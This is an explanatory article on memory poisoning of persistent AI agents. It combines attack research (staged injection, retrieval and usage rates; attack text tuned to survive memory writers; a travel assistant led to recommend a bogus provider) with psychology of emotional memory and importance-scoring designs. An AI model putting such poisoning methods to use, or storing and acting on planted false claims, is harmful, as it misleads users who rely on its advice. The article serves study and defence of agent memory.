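# Memory poisoning of persistent AI agents through salient content

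## How agents store what they read, and how false content gets in

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not retain information between conversations by itself. A persistent agent is an AI system built around such a model that saves information in a memory store, such as a folder of text files or a database, and uses it in later tasks. Most of this information is mundane. Microsoft (2026) lists preferred formats, details of past projects, key contacts, recurring tasks, and standing rules such as a request for formal replies.

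Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it. An agent reads far more than it can usefully keep, so the system has to select what to store. An attacker might exploit that selection by making a false claim look important, urgent or emotionally charged, and the agent might later treat the claim as fact.

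Much of the evidence concerns wording and apparent importance, and few studies directly test emotional charge. Liu and Chen (2026), in *MemEmo*, call the handling of emotional information by memory systems "underexamined". They tested five systems on extracting, updating and recalling emotional information and on spotting conflicts in it, and none had a combined score above 45%. They did not test attacks, so it is unclear whether systems that track a user's moods poorly are also easy to fool with distressing lies.

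### From a web page to a later answer

In March, for example, a user asks a travel assistant to summarize a web page about travel disruption. The page is mostly accurate but falsely states that a certain airline has collapsed. The page's text enters the model's context window, the stretch of text the model can process at one time. The memory writer, the model or component that decides what to save and how to word it, selects the collapse and saves a short note that the airline has stopped flying. When the session ends, the page leaves the context window, but the note stays in the memory store with the user's seat preferences and past trips.

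In June, three months after anyone last mentioned the web page, the user asks for flights to Lisbon. A retrieval step searches the store and places the note in the model's context next to the new request. The assistant then leaves the airline out of its suggestions, or advises a user who already holds a ticket to rebook. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar case from the security firm Forcepoint. Hidden text on a travel-disruption page names a bogus emergency booking provider, and a month later the assistant recommends that provider to a user with a cancelled flight.

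Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the process into two lines of notation. The first covers the session in which the agent reads the page:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

The second covers the later session:

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

The symbols stand for the following.

- U is everything the agent takes in during the first session. It has two parts, U = (q, d), where q is the user's request (the summary) and d is the attached or linked content (the web page).
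- M is the memory store before that session and M' is the store after it.
- W is the memory writer. It takes M as well as U, because what the store already holds can affect what seems worth adding.
- U' is the user's input in the later session, here the question about Lisbon.
- R is the retrieval mechanism, which picks entries from M' in light of U'.
- G is the language model producing the response, and y is that response, which may be an answer or an action such as a booking.

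The web page, d, appears only in the first line, so when the agent later produces y, it can get the claim only from what W wrote.

The union sign ∪ in the notation is too simple because it only adds entries, whereas real stores also edit and delete existing ones. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation includes commands for replacing text and deleting files in the memory Claude keeps between sessions. ChatGPT's memory now revises a note about an upcoming trip into a note about a past one. Such edits can reword a false claim after it is stored, or remove it.

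A false claim has to get through three stages, and Pulipaka and colleagues measure each with its own rate:

- The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the writer saves a claim with the attacker's intended meaning. Saving some other memory from the same page does not count.
- The retrieval rate is the share of successfully saved claims that the retrieval step brings back in a later session.
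- The usage rate is the share of later sessions in which the claim changes the agent's behaviour, given that the agent has retrieved it.

Each rate is conditional on success at the previous stage, so the chance of the whole attack working is the product of the rates. Suppose 80% of attempts lead to a saved claim, 90% of saved claims are later retrieved, and half of those change what the agent does. The attack then works 36% of the time, much less than the 80% likely to appear in a headline. The retrieval rate depends heavily on what the user later asks. A note about a defunct airline is much more likely to be retrieved when the user asks about flights than when they ask for a recipe.

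The stages also interfere with one another. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, point out that a memory writer seldom copies text. It summarises, compresses, filters and rewords it, so an attacker's carefully chosen phrases may not survive. They ran four published attacks against four open-source memory systems. When they placed the attack text directly in the store, the retrieval step found it 93.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% after the text had passed through the writer. Wording meant to help retrieval can also make a claim less likely to be saved. Tuning the text to resemble likely future questions cut the rate at which writers saved its harmful part from 59.4% to 47.3%.

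### Two ways of writing, three ways of retrieving

In one common design, the model selects information to save during a task and calls a memory tool to save it. With Anthropic's tool, for example, the model requests a file operation and the developer's application carries it out. When the tool is on, the system also instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works, on the assumption that its context could be lost at any moment. This is sensible for long tasks, but it also means the model writes often and reads back what it wrote. ChatGPT's saved memories feature, introduced in April 2024, stored information less often. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it relied on strong cues, such as a user's explicit request to remember something.

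The other design gives the job to a separate manager that watches the conversation and extracts facts from it. Mem0, an open-source memory system used in many of the attack studies, works this way. So does the background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, first released in April 2025, which uses past chats to create memories that nobody explicitly asked for. A summary written at the end of each session serves a similar purpose. For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a travel chatbot with such a summariser. They showed that a malicious web page could steer the summary while the chatbot's visible reply stayed normal, so the user had nothing to notice. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that an external manager may run after the conversation, so it can be working on hostile content that the system has already taken in.

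Who does the writing matters less for the present question than what sets it off. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four triggers:

1. An explicit instruction to save something.
2. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's background instructions to the model.
3. Compaction, in which the system condenses a long history because space is running out or the session is closing.
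4. The completion of a task that the agent turns into a reusable procedure.

Given an explicit instruction, the agent stores what the text dictates without assessing its value. The other triggers leave the decision to the model, often with little guidance. Dash and colleagues cite policies that amount to saving whatever is relevant or important. They also describe attacks that rely on repetition, in which the model treats a claim that recurs across several inputs as important during compaction and stores it.

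The false airline story can therefore be saved without a hidden command. Indirect prompt injection, where an AI treats text hidden in a document, page or message as an instruction, is one way to get content into memory. A plain factual sentence can also get in if it fits the saving policy, and it is harder to catch because it looks just like the legitimate news around it.

Agents commonly retrieve memories in one of three ways. Some use similarity search, which converts each memory and each new question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and returns the few memories nearest the question. Others use a second language model to select the stored entries that seem useful. The simplest design puts every memory in context. For instance, at the start of every conversation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code loads the notes it has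 written for itself.

Salience affects retrieval to different degrees in these designs. Pure similarity search doesn't account for importance, so alarming words help a claim get retrieved only if they resemble the query. Some systems also rank memories by recency or a stored importance score, which changes this. If a model selects the memories, how grave an entry sounds could plausibly influence its choice. If the system loads every memory into context, salience has no effect on retrieval, and the attacker's only difficulty is getting the claim saved and used.

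### How memory poisoning differs from its neighbours

Ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the context. If the travel page misled the assistant only during the March session, the user would get a bad summary and the damage would end there. Memory poisoning requires only one successful write, according to Dash and colleagues. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), threat-intelligence specialist David Kasabji said that memory poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards".

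Another related attack poisons a fixed document collection, which many AI systems search but never write to. An attacker who slips a false airline notice into a company's travel library does not have to get it past a memory writer, and the agent retrieves the notice in its original words. An administrator can in principle trace the claim to a file and remove it, but agent memory usually keeps no record that would allow this. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the record of who said something, where and when. The note in the travel assistant's memory may contain only the claim that the airline has stopped flying, without its source.

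*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where a language model's information can be stored: the weights (the numbers fixed during training), the context window, and external storage. Poisoning the training data alters the model itself by changing its weights (G in the notation), whereas memory poisoning changes M and leaves G as it was. Training-data poisoning therefore leaves no entry that a user could open and delete.

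Security bodies have begun to make the same distinctions. The open security community OWASP (2025) includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as attacker-controlled content that the system continues to trust over time. OWASP's separate list for language models in general has distinct entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for weaknesses in embeddings.

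### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here controls only part of d, the content the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, see the model's weights or system prompt, pose as the user, or take part in the later conversation. Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. both make roughly these assumptions, which fit anyone who can publish a web page, send an email or post a product review.

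Despite these limits, the attacker can guess the subject of the user's future question without knowing the exact question, since a false claim about an airline is useful mainly when someone is booking travel. Zang and colleagues also let their attacker test the text on private copies of common memory systems and refine it until it survives all three stages there, before any real agent reads it.

This account leaves out stronger attackers. AgentPoison, an earlier and much-cited attack, assumes that the attacker can place entries directly in the store. In MINJA, the attacker chats with the agent and relies on its memory being shared with the victim's sessions. Microsoft found a borderline case in real use, where companies promote themselves through links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. That text arrives as q, apparently from the user, when it should count as d.

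The attacker wants to create a planted belief, a false stored claim that the agent later retrieves and acts on. The term does not imply inner experience. There are at least two kinds of planted belief, and research does not cover them equally. Pulipaka and colleagues tested fabricated memories about the user, such as invented preferences or working habits, whereas the airline story is a claim about the world. A memory writer built to collect facts about its user may treat the two kinds quite differently, so success rates for one are only a rough guide to the other.

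### Kinds of salience

Salience is whatever makes an item stand out as worth attention or storage. The word covers several things that are easy to run together.

Emotional charge is the one that connects the subject to human memory. Psychologists describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense it is). The travel page could make the same factual claim, that the airline has collapsed, in one dry line or in an account that dwells on families stranded overnight and a missed wedding.

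Urgent or authoritative wording need not be emotional. The page could, for example, present the airline's collapse as an official notice requiring immediate action. Relevance depends more on the reader than on style. A user who flies with that airline every month has a good reason to want the news saved, even if the page reports it dully. Novelty and repetition can also make an item stand out.

Some designers of memory systems already distinguish emotional salience from relevance. *PsychoAgent* (2026) proposes a memory architecture with a separate salience stage, because it argues that matching by meaning cannot distinguish an event that is merely on topic from one with unresolved emotional significance. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) lists emotional salience, repeated activation, contextual importance and relevance to decisions as separate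 reasons to move something into long-term storage. Systems like these explicitly use emotion to decide what the agent keeps. If an agent is told only to save what is important, emotion could influence its choice only through the model's reading of the text.

Outside a designed test, different kinds of salience occur together. News that an airline has failed is distressing, urgent and relevant to a traveller, so if an agent saves it more readily than a report on airport parking, any of the three could be the reason. Separating them requires versions of a page that make the same claim to the same user and differ in only one respect. The attack studies had no reason to do this, because they were looking for wording that works. Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, had one language model propose attack texts while another criticised the failures, sometimes because the false memory had not seemed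 relevant enough to the user. The resulting texts could be changing several kinds of salience at once, so the success rates cannot be used to tell which kind affected what the memory writer saved.

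## How emotion changes what people remember, rightly and wrongly

Psychologists have long varied the emotion in an event while keeping most of the rest the same, which the attack studies had no reason to do. They have told a frightening story and a dull one over similar slides, used a drug to dampen the body's response to fear, and planted false details in people's memories of upsetting scenes. Their subjects were people, with bodies and moods, so the results suggest hypotheses about AI agents but are not evidence about them. The hypotheses are useful because they distinguish how likely people are to remember an event, how sure they later are of it, and how much of it they get right.

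### From arousal to a stronger memory

People usually remember emotional events better than ordinary ones. *Stimulation of the noradrenergic system enhances and blockade reduces memory* (O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, 1999) cites a study in Japan of 51 people with Alzheimer's disease who had lived through the Kobe earthquake and had a brain scan soon after it. Six to ten weeks after the earthquake, 86.3% remembered it, but only 31.4% remembered the scan. Emotion may not fully explain the difference, because an earthquake is also rarer than a scan and has larger consequences, and people go on talking about it for weeks.

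The case for emotion as a cause rests on how the brain forms memories. It does not finish a memory at the moment of the experience, but stabilises it over the following minutes and hours, a process that psychologists call consolidation. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2014), the neurobiologist James McGaugh describes rats whose memory of their training suffered if they received electroconvulsive shock straight afterwards. A shock several hours later did less harm. Low doses of stimulants worked in the other direction and improved memory, again only if the animals got them soon after training. So for a while the body can still strengthen or weaken a new memory, and on McGaugh's account stress hormones do the strengthening in everyday life:

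1. An arousing event makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol.
2. Cortisol passes freely into the brain. Adrenaline hardly does, but it acts on the vagus nerve, which carries signals up to the brainstem, and cells there respond by releasing a related chemical, noradrenaline, in other parts of the brain.
3. Noradrenaline activates the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, and above all its basolateral region.
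4. The amygdala acts on other regions, such as the hippocampus and the cortex, which then store the event more strongly.

On this view, the amygdala regulates memories that other regions hold. Cahill and McGaugh (1998), in *Mechanisms of emotional arousal and lasting declarative memory*, describe a test in rats that had just been trained in a water maze, some to swim to a particular place and others to follow a visible cue. A dose of amphetamine in the hippocampus improved memory only for the place, while a dose in the caudate nucleus improved memory only for the cue. A dose in the amygdala improved both. That improvement remained when the researchers switched off the amygdala before the final test, so the memory itself must have been somewhere else.

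The few people with damage confined to the amygdala seem to react normally to upsetting material, but the emotion does not improve their memory of it. One patient told the investigators how strongly she disliked a particular image and later showed no enhanced recall of it. Even in people, then, a strong reaction does not guarantee a strong memory, and a further process has to turn one into the other. In a brain imaging study of healthy volunteers, activity in the right amygdala during upsetting films correlated at 0.93 with how well they recalled the films three weeks later, while activity during neutral films did not correlate with recall. A correlation that high in a small imaging study probably overstates the link, but the difference between the two kinds of film fits the theory.

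Since the hormones arrive after the event, something unrelated to the event can trigger them. In one experiment that McGaugh describes, people learned a list of words and then watched a short video, either a comedy or a film of surgery. Watching either video within 30 minutes of learning the list improved memory for the words a week later. The comedy worked as well as the surgery film, which suggests that the improvement came from arousal, the intensity of the emotion, rather than valence, how pleasant or unpleasant it was.

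### Blocking the response with a drug

Larry Cahill and colleagues (1994) tested the hormone account directly in people. Participants watched slides about a boy while listening to one of two stories. In the emotional version, a car hits the boy partway through, and surgeons struggle to reattach his severed feet. In the neutral version, the boy watches a routine hospital drill with a dummy. An hour before the slides, half the participants took 40 mg of propranolol, a beta blocker that stops adrenaline and noradrenaline from acting on certain receptors. The other half took a placebo. A week later, everyone took a surprise memory test.

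People who took propranolol before hearing a story about an accident remembered less of its emotional middle section than people who took a placebo, but the drug made no difference to memory for a neutral story. *Propranolol's effects on the consolidation and reconsolidation of long-term emotional memory* (Lonergan, Olivera-Figueroa and colleagues, 2013) puts the difference for the accident story at 1.15 standard deviations. That estimate is based on just 11 people on propranolol and 8 on placebo, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 2.09.

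The road accident and the hospital drill differ in their facts as well as their emotion, so people could remember the accident better because it is stranger or makes a better plot. The drug comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it heard the accident story and only the pill differed.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Memory for emotional events* (Van Stegeren, Everaerd and colleagues, 1998) found the effect again with propranolol but not with nadolol, a beta blocker that acts mainly outside the brain. This suggests that the relevant receptors are in the brain and not, say, in the heart. *Memory for emotional material* (O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues) used the same slides with the accident story and found no difference between propranolol and placebo, even though Cahill was on the team.

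The same group then tested drugs with opposing effects on this system. They gave 36 young adults yohimbine, which stimulates noradrenaline activity, or the beta blocker metoprolol, or a placebo. A week later, the yohimbine group recalled an average of 3.3 of the four slides in the accident section, the placebo group 2.8 and the metoprolol group 2.0. The groups had rated their emotional reactions to the story about equally, so the drugs seem to have changed what people remembered without changing how they said they felt. On the multiple-choice test, however, the predicted ordering was statistically significant for the story's calm ending but not for the accident.

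When Lonergan and colleagues pooled ten such experiments with 259 people in total, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, well under half of Cahill's figure. Small first studies often overstate an effect, and Cahill's probably did. It is also somewhat unclear when the drug acts. In *Consolidation and reconsolidation are impaired by oral propranolol*, Thomas, Saumier and colleagues found reliable memory loss when people took the pill about an hour before learning, but not when they took it afterwards. If propranolol interferes with consolidation, a dose after learning should work too, but a pill takes 60 to 90 minutes to reach its peak in the blood, so a later dose may act too late. Lonergan and colleagues add that propranolol does not affect memory for neutral stories, which would be odd if it only made people less attentive.

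### Which details arousal favours

A person may remember an upsetting event well and still forget much of what surrounded it. In *Arousal-Biased Competition in Perception and Memory* (2011), Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland proposed that details compete for a person's limited attention, and that arousal strengthens those already ahead and weakens the rest. A detail may be ahead because it stands out to the senses or because it matters to what the person is trying to do.

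The theory therefore predicts that emotion can strengthen memory for a neutral detail if the reader needs it, so emotional details are not always remembered better than neutral ones. Suppose a traveller with a ticket for Friday reads that the airline has collapsed. The shock should make the flight date, a neutral fact the traveller badly needs, more memorable, and the page's advice on airport parking less memorable. For a reader who is comparing car parks, the parking advice might become more memorable instead.

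Experiments support the first half of the theory better than the second. The review *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* describes work in which an emotional image improved memory for the neutral object shown just before it if people were prioritizing that object, and worsened it if they were not. In *Encoding of goal-relevant stimuli is strengthened by emotional arousal in memory*, researchers showed people several objects, cued two of them, and then presented an arousing signal. The signal improved memory for the objects that mattered to the task but did not suppress memory for the rest. In a second study, where the task was to remember everything, the signal improved memory for all the objects, though more for those in the cued location.

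An older line of research distinguishes an event's central details from its peripheral ones. Arousal narrows attention to the centre of a scene, so people tend to remember the central emotional item better and its surroundings worse. *Emerging Directions in Emotional Episodic Memory* describes a proposed refinement in which emotion strengthens the links among features of a single object and weakens the links between objects. A witness to a robbery may recall the colour of the gun but not who was standing beside the robber. The link between a piece of news and the person who passed it on seems to be of the weaker kind, although the experiments behind this proposal used items such as objects and pictures.

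If Mather and Sutherland are right, emotional charge and relevance amplify each other's effects, which matters for any test meant to separate kinds of salience. A test that varied a message's emotion for only one kind of reader could easily miss the effect of emotion or exaggerate it. None of these experiments varied urgent or authoritative wording.

### Vivid, confident and no more consistent

People often say they will never forget where they were when they heard some terrible news. Psychologists call this a flashbulb memory. It is a memory of the circumstances in which someone learned of an event, such as who told them and where, so it is largely a memory of provenance.

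Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, tested how reliable these memories are. On September 12, 2001, they asked 54 Duke University students how they had heard about the previous day's attacks. They also asked each student about an ordinary event from the days before, such as a party or a study session. A third of the students answered the same questions again after one week, a third after six weeks and a third after 32 weeks. Two coders then compared each student's accounts detail by detail. They counted a change from "a friend" to "Sue" as consistent, but not a change from "Mike" to "Sue".

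Over time, the students' memories of September 11 and of ordinary events such as parties and studying lost consistent details and gained contradictions at about the same rate. The students also rated how far they believed each event had really happened as they remembered it, and whether anyone could persuade them that they were wrong. Their belief in the ordinary memories fell over the months, but their belief in the September 11 memories stayed high, as did their vividness. Students who at first reported stronger bodily reactions, such as a pounding heart, later believed more strongly in their September 11 memories, but those memories were no more consistent than other students'.

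Consistency is only a stand-in for accuracy here, since a student could give the same wrong answer twice. The study also cannot prove that emotion caused the confidence. The students had thought and talked about September 11 far more than about the ordinary event (average ratings of 5.23 and 2.46 on a seven-point scale), and repetition alone might make a memory feel more certain. Still, Talarico and Rubin (2007) found the same gap between belief and consistency over a full year in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*.

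In a much larger study, *A Ten-year Follow-up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) surveyed people across the United States within a week of September 11 and again 11, 25 and 119 months later. People forgot quickly in the first year and much more slowly after that. When their account of how they had heard the news changed, they tended to repeat the changed version in later surveys. They were more likely to correct their mistakes about the attack itself, probably because television and newspapers kept repeating the public facts, whereas nobody was in a position to correct a person's private memory of who had phoned them. This suggests that false memories last longest when no outside source contradicts them.

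People are also poor at remembering the emotion itself. In an earlier report from the same project, Hirst, Meksin and colleagues found that people remembered how they had felt less well than where they had been and who had told them. Some AI memory systems attach an emotional tag to a memory, a label or number that records its emotional charge. The tag is only loosely comparable to a person's recollection of their feelings, because it does not drift, although a later rewrite can change it.

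### How a question can change a memory

The errors described so far come from people's own forgetting, but other people can also introduce errors. The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it.

In their classic study *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they made contact, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated an average of about 41 miles per hour, compared with 34 for "hit" and about 32 for "contacted".

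This result alone does not show that anyone's memory changed. People judge speed badly, and the verb may have influenced the estimates of students who were wavering between 30 and 40. So Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a crash. Fifty were then asked about speed with the verb "smashed", fifty with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group that had not been asked about speed.

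The students who remembered broken glass had apparently combined what they saw with what the question implied, since a violent collision usually breaks glass. Two-thirds of the "smashed" group did not make this mistake, so people overstate the result when they cite the experiment as proof that memory is hopelessly pliable.

"Smashed" is more dramatic than "hit", but it also implies a faster and more damaging crash, so the experiment can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of information. A careful reader who felt nothing could draw the same conclusion about the glass. Any test on an agent has the same problem if the alarming version of a page also suggests different facts.

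False information may leave the original memory intact. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) showed people a scene with a tool in it, such as a hammer, and later gave some of them a text that called it a screwdriver. The misled group did worse when choosing between a hammer and a screwdriver, but when the choice was between a hammer and a wrench, they chose the hammer nearly as often as everyone else. McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that much of the usual effect comes from people who never noticed the tool and trust the text, or who remember both versions and defer to the experimenter. Some later studies have also found a small loss of the original memory. This is easier to check in an agent, because a researcher can inspect the memory store to see whether the new claim replaced the old entry or was added alongside it.

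The misinformation effect matches only some cases of memory poisoning. The students had watched the film, so they had a true memory that competed with the false detail. The travel assistant in the airline example starts with no information about the airline's finances, so the false notice contradicts nothing it has stored. A closer match would be an assistant that had already stored a correct note about the airline's timetable and then read a page that contradicted it.

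### Whether emotion makes people easier to mislead

Researchers have found evidence that emotion protects people against false suggestions and evidence that it makes them more susceptible. Emotion might protect people by strengthening memory, since a firm memory leaves less room for false suggestions. But it could make them more susceptible if it mostly strengthens their memory of the centre of an event and their confidence in what they remember. The results depend a good deal on where each experiment introduced the emotion and which details it tested.

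In *Blinded by Emotion?*, Stephen Porter, Leanne Spencer and Angela Birt (2003) showed people a positive, neutral or negative scene and then asked some of them misleading questions about it. People who had seen the negative scene were the most likely to report a major detail that had never been there.

In *The Power of Emotion Versus the Power of Suggestion*, Ilse Van Damme and Karolien Smets (2014) tested memory for central and peripheral details separately. After negative scenes, people were more open to false suggestions about peripheral details, while their memory of central details was more resistant. This fits the idea that arousal narrows attention. It also means that two researchers could use the same distressing picture and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether their false suggestions concerned the victim or the background. The distinction does not explain every result,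 because Porter and colleagues had successfully planted a major detail.

Sarah Bookbinder and Charles Brainerd (2016) reviewed the literature in *Emotion and False Memory* and found that negative content in the material people have to remember tends to increase false memories. A negative mood in the person remembering tends to reduce them, at least when an experimenter induces it. Long-lasting low mood, as in depression, is associated with more false memories, although that evidence is only correlational.

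Their explanation relies on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both a verbatim record of an event's exact form and a record of its gist, or general meaning. Negative content mainly affects the gist. A crash scene has an obvious theme, so a false detail that suits the theme, such as an ambulance, feels familiar. Mood mainly affects the verbatim record, and a person in a bad mood may attend more closely to what was shown. This would explain why negative content and negative mood can have opposite effects on memory.

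Other differences between the experiments add to the conflict. Negative pictures are usually more arousing than neutral ones, and unless researchers match the arousal, they cannot tell whether negativity or arousal had the effect. The type of test also matters. Schwabe (2013) notes that emotion can sometimes raise the rate of false alarms, in which people say they recognise something they have never seen. A person who says yes more readily after an emotional scene will score well on the true items and badly on the false ones, so a study that reports only one of these scores will be misleading. Delay can matter too, because a benefit that depends on consolidation needs time to appear.

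These studies don't directly test what an attacker would do. Porter and colleagues and Van Damme and Smets put the emotion in the original scene and then suggested a false detail about it, whereas an attacker would put the emotion in the false claim itself. For example, someone might calmly read a timetable and then see a harrowing false report that the airline has gone bankrupt. The evidence on negative content suggests that the reader would remember the gist of the report well, but it doesn't show whether they would believe it over the timetable.

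### What has no counterpart in software

Most of the human mechanism is missing from an agent. It has no adrenal glands, vagus nerve or amygdala, so a drug like propranolol would have nothing to block. It also lacks consolidation in the human sense. Once a memory writer has saved a note, the note does not grow stronger over the next few hours or weaken over the next few months. Liang and colleagues use the language of brain science for both kinds of memory, but in agents they describe distilling raw text into structured records, which is a form of writing. A comedy film after a vocabulary lesson could not strengthen the agent's notes on the lesson unless something prompted the agent to revise them.

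Mood is harder to find an equivalent for in an AI agent. A person can be gloomy while reading a cheerful page, and the mood and the page have separate effects. Earlier messages in an agent's context might affect how it treats a new one, but they are still text. Even *PsychoAgent*, which deliberately builds emotional salience into its system's memory, claims no equivalence with the brain.

The human experiments manipulated or measured the emotions of the person doing the remembering. A memory writer has only the text, so it is roughly in the position of an observer guessing what someone else will remember, and observers may not be very good at this. In *The Emotion-Memory Link*, Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 30 video conversations among 42 people in 12 groups. Trained observers rated each group's apparent pleasure and arousal in every 15-second stretch. Straight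 after each conversation, the participants listed the moments they remembered and then found them in the recording, 419 in all. The link between the ratings and the remembered moments was no stronger than chance could explain. The ratings described whole groups and the memory test came almost immediately, so a link could still exist for individuals or after a longer delay. Still, the emotion a system detects on the surface of a conversation may not show what people will remember.

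An agent could still behave as if emotion mattered, but for a different reason. A language model learns from human writing, in which people usually describe serious events in serious terms, so it might treat a distressing tone as a sign of importance. This would be a learned association between words, and it could be strong in one model and absent in another.

### Three predictions for an agent

The human findings suggest three effects, and each needs its own test because in people they can occur separately.

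**Preferential storage.** A memory writer should save a claim more often when the page reports it in distressing terms than when it reports it flatly, a difference the injection rate would measure. Under Mather and Sutherland's theory, the gap should be wider for a user who flies with the airline than for one who never does, and duller items on the same page might be left out of memory. The test also needs a third version of the page, with an unemotional official notice. If the claim is saved as often from the notice as from the account of stranded families, the result gives no reason to credit emotion in particular.

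**Excess confidence.** If agents share this human bias, they will treat a distressing memory as more certain than its evidence warrants. The students continued to believe strongly in their memories even as their accounts became less consistent. A stored note does not fade, so an agent's excess confidence would have to arise at a particular step. The memory writer might drop a word such as "reportedly" when it saves the claim, or the model might act more readily on an alarming note when it later retrieves one. To test for the retrieval effect alone, a researcher could put two equally well-supported notes directly into the store, one alarming and one plain, and compare how often the model uses each. Inserting the notes directly would also keep a difference in storage from being mistaken for a difference in confidence.

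**Distortion of side details.** The note should preserve the main point of a distressing story but be less reliable about details such as the date, the routes affected or who reported it. A false side detail might therefore get into memory more easily in a true and upsetting story than in a dull one. This prediction is the least certain of the three because the human studies disagree so much. The test would keep the airline's collapse true and put the error in a side detail, such as the refund deadline, because a page whose main claim is false can only show whether the agent stores that claim.

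## How agents score importance and emotion

Stress hormones strengthen people's memories of frightening events. A developer can build a similar bias into an AI agent by giving each memory a score that affects whether the agent keeps or retrieves it. Some systems use one score for general importance, and others add a second for emotion. A language model usually assigns the scores by reading the memory's text, which an attacker may have written.

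### An importance rating for every memory

The best-known design comes from a simulated town. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described 25 characters who went to work, gossiped and organised a Valentine's Day party, all run by the GPT-3.5 model that was then behind ChatGPT. The software saved everything a character perceived, down to an empty refrigerator, as a dated line of text. This soon came to more text than the model could process at once. Before each decision, the software therefore scored the character's memories and gave the model the highest-ranked ones that fitted:

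score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

- Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six days.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The software asks the language model for it once, when it creates the memory.
- Relevance is the similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the character's current situation.

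The software rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The α terms are adjustable weights, which Park and colleagues all set to 1.

The importance rating is based on emotion. The prompt has the model rate a memory's "likely poignancy" on a scale with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up or a college acceptance at the top. The model gave a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Since the top of the scale includes both a happy event and a sad one, the rating measures something close to arousal, regardless of valence.

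This made sense for simulated townspeople, whose job was to behave believably, but it suits a travel assistant less well. The assistant must remember a changed departure time even though it isn't poignant, while a moving story about a stranger's missed wedding could get a high rating and be useless. The design keeps relevance separate but merges emotional charge with importance.

The software saves every memory, whatever its rating. An attacker who could raise the rating would therefore increase the retrieval rate but not the injection rate.

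### How ratings trigger reflection

The software also adds up the ratings of a character's latest experiences. When the sum passes 150, it starts a process called reflection, which happened about two or three times per game day:

1. The model reads the 100 most recent memories and proposes three general questions that they could answer.
2. The software searches the character's memories for material on each question.
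3. The model draws conclusions from what the search found and cites the memories that support each one.
4. The software saves the conclusions as new memories, with pointers to the old ones.

Reflection can change what a character does. When a user asked a student named Klaus to choose someone to spend an hour with, the model at first picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus often passed but hardly knew. With reflections available, it picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

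One inflated rating would barely bring reflection forward, because raising a false claim's rating from 3 to 9 adds only six points towards the threshold of 150. It would take 17 events rated 9 to pass it. The greater risk is that the agent bases a conclusion on the false claim. A travel assistant built this way might read one false report about an airline's collapse and conclude that its user should avoid small airlines. The assistant would store that conclusion as a separate memory, which would remain after someone deleted the false report unless the system also followed the pointers and removed the memories that depended on the report.

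### Extra weight for bad news

If a character in the simulated town receives a compliment and an insult of equal intensity, the formula treats them alike, whereas people tend to remember the insult longer. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) have students add this bias to the town's software and see what changes.

They call the modified design NEVER, after a theory of human memory. Bowen, Kark and Kensinger (2017), in *NEVER forget*, proposed that "negative emotional valence enhances recapitulation", where recapitulation means that the brain returns to an earlier state of activity when a person remembers something. Nothing like that happens in the software, which simply adds a fourth term to the score:

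score = recency + relevance + importance + V

When the software creates a memory, it also assesses how positive or negative the memory is. V is the strength of that valence on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the memory is negative. A memory with a strength of 0.8 therefore has a V of 0.8 if it is positive and 1.2 if it is negative, and a neutral memory has a V of 0. V can reach 1.5, more than any other term can contribute.

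The exercise takes place in a café with two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, who have matching personality descriptions and the same moody, sometimes confrontational manager. Only Dolores has the negativity bias. van Duijn and colleagues call its effects "measurable" but give no figures. A single comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, since the manager might happen to treat the two differently. The textbook also warns that changing one word in a personality description can alter how a character behaves.

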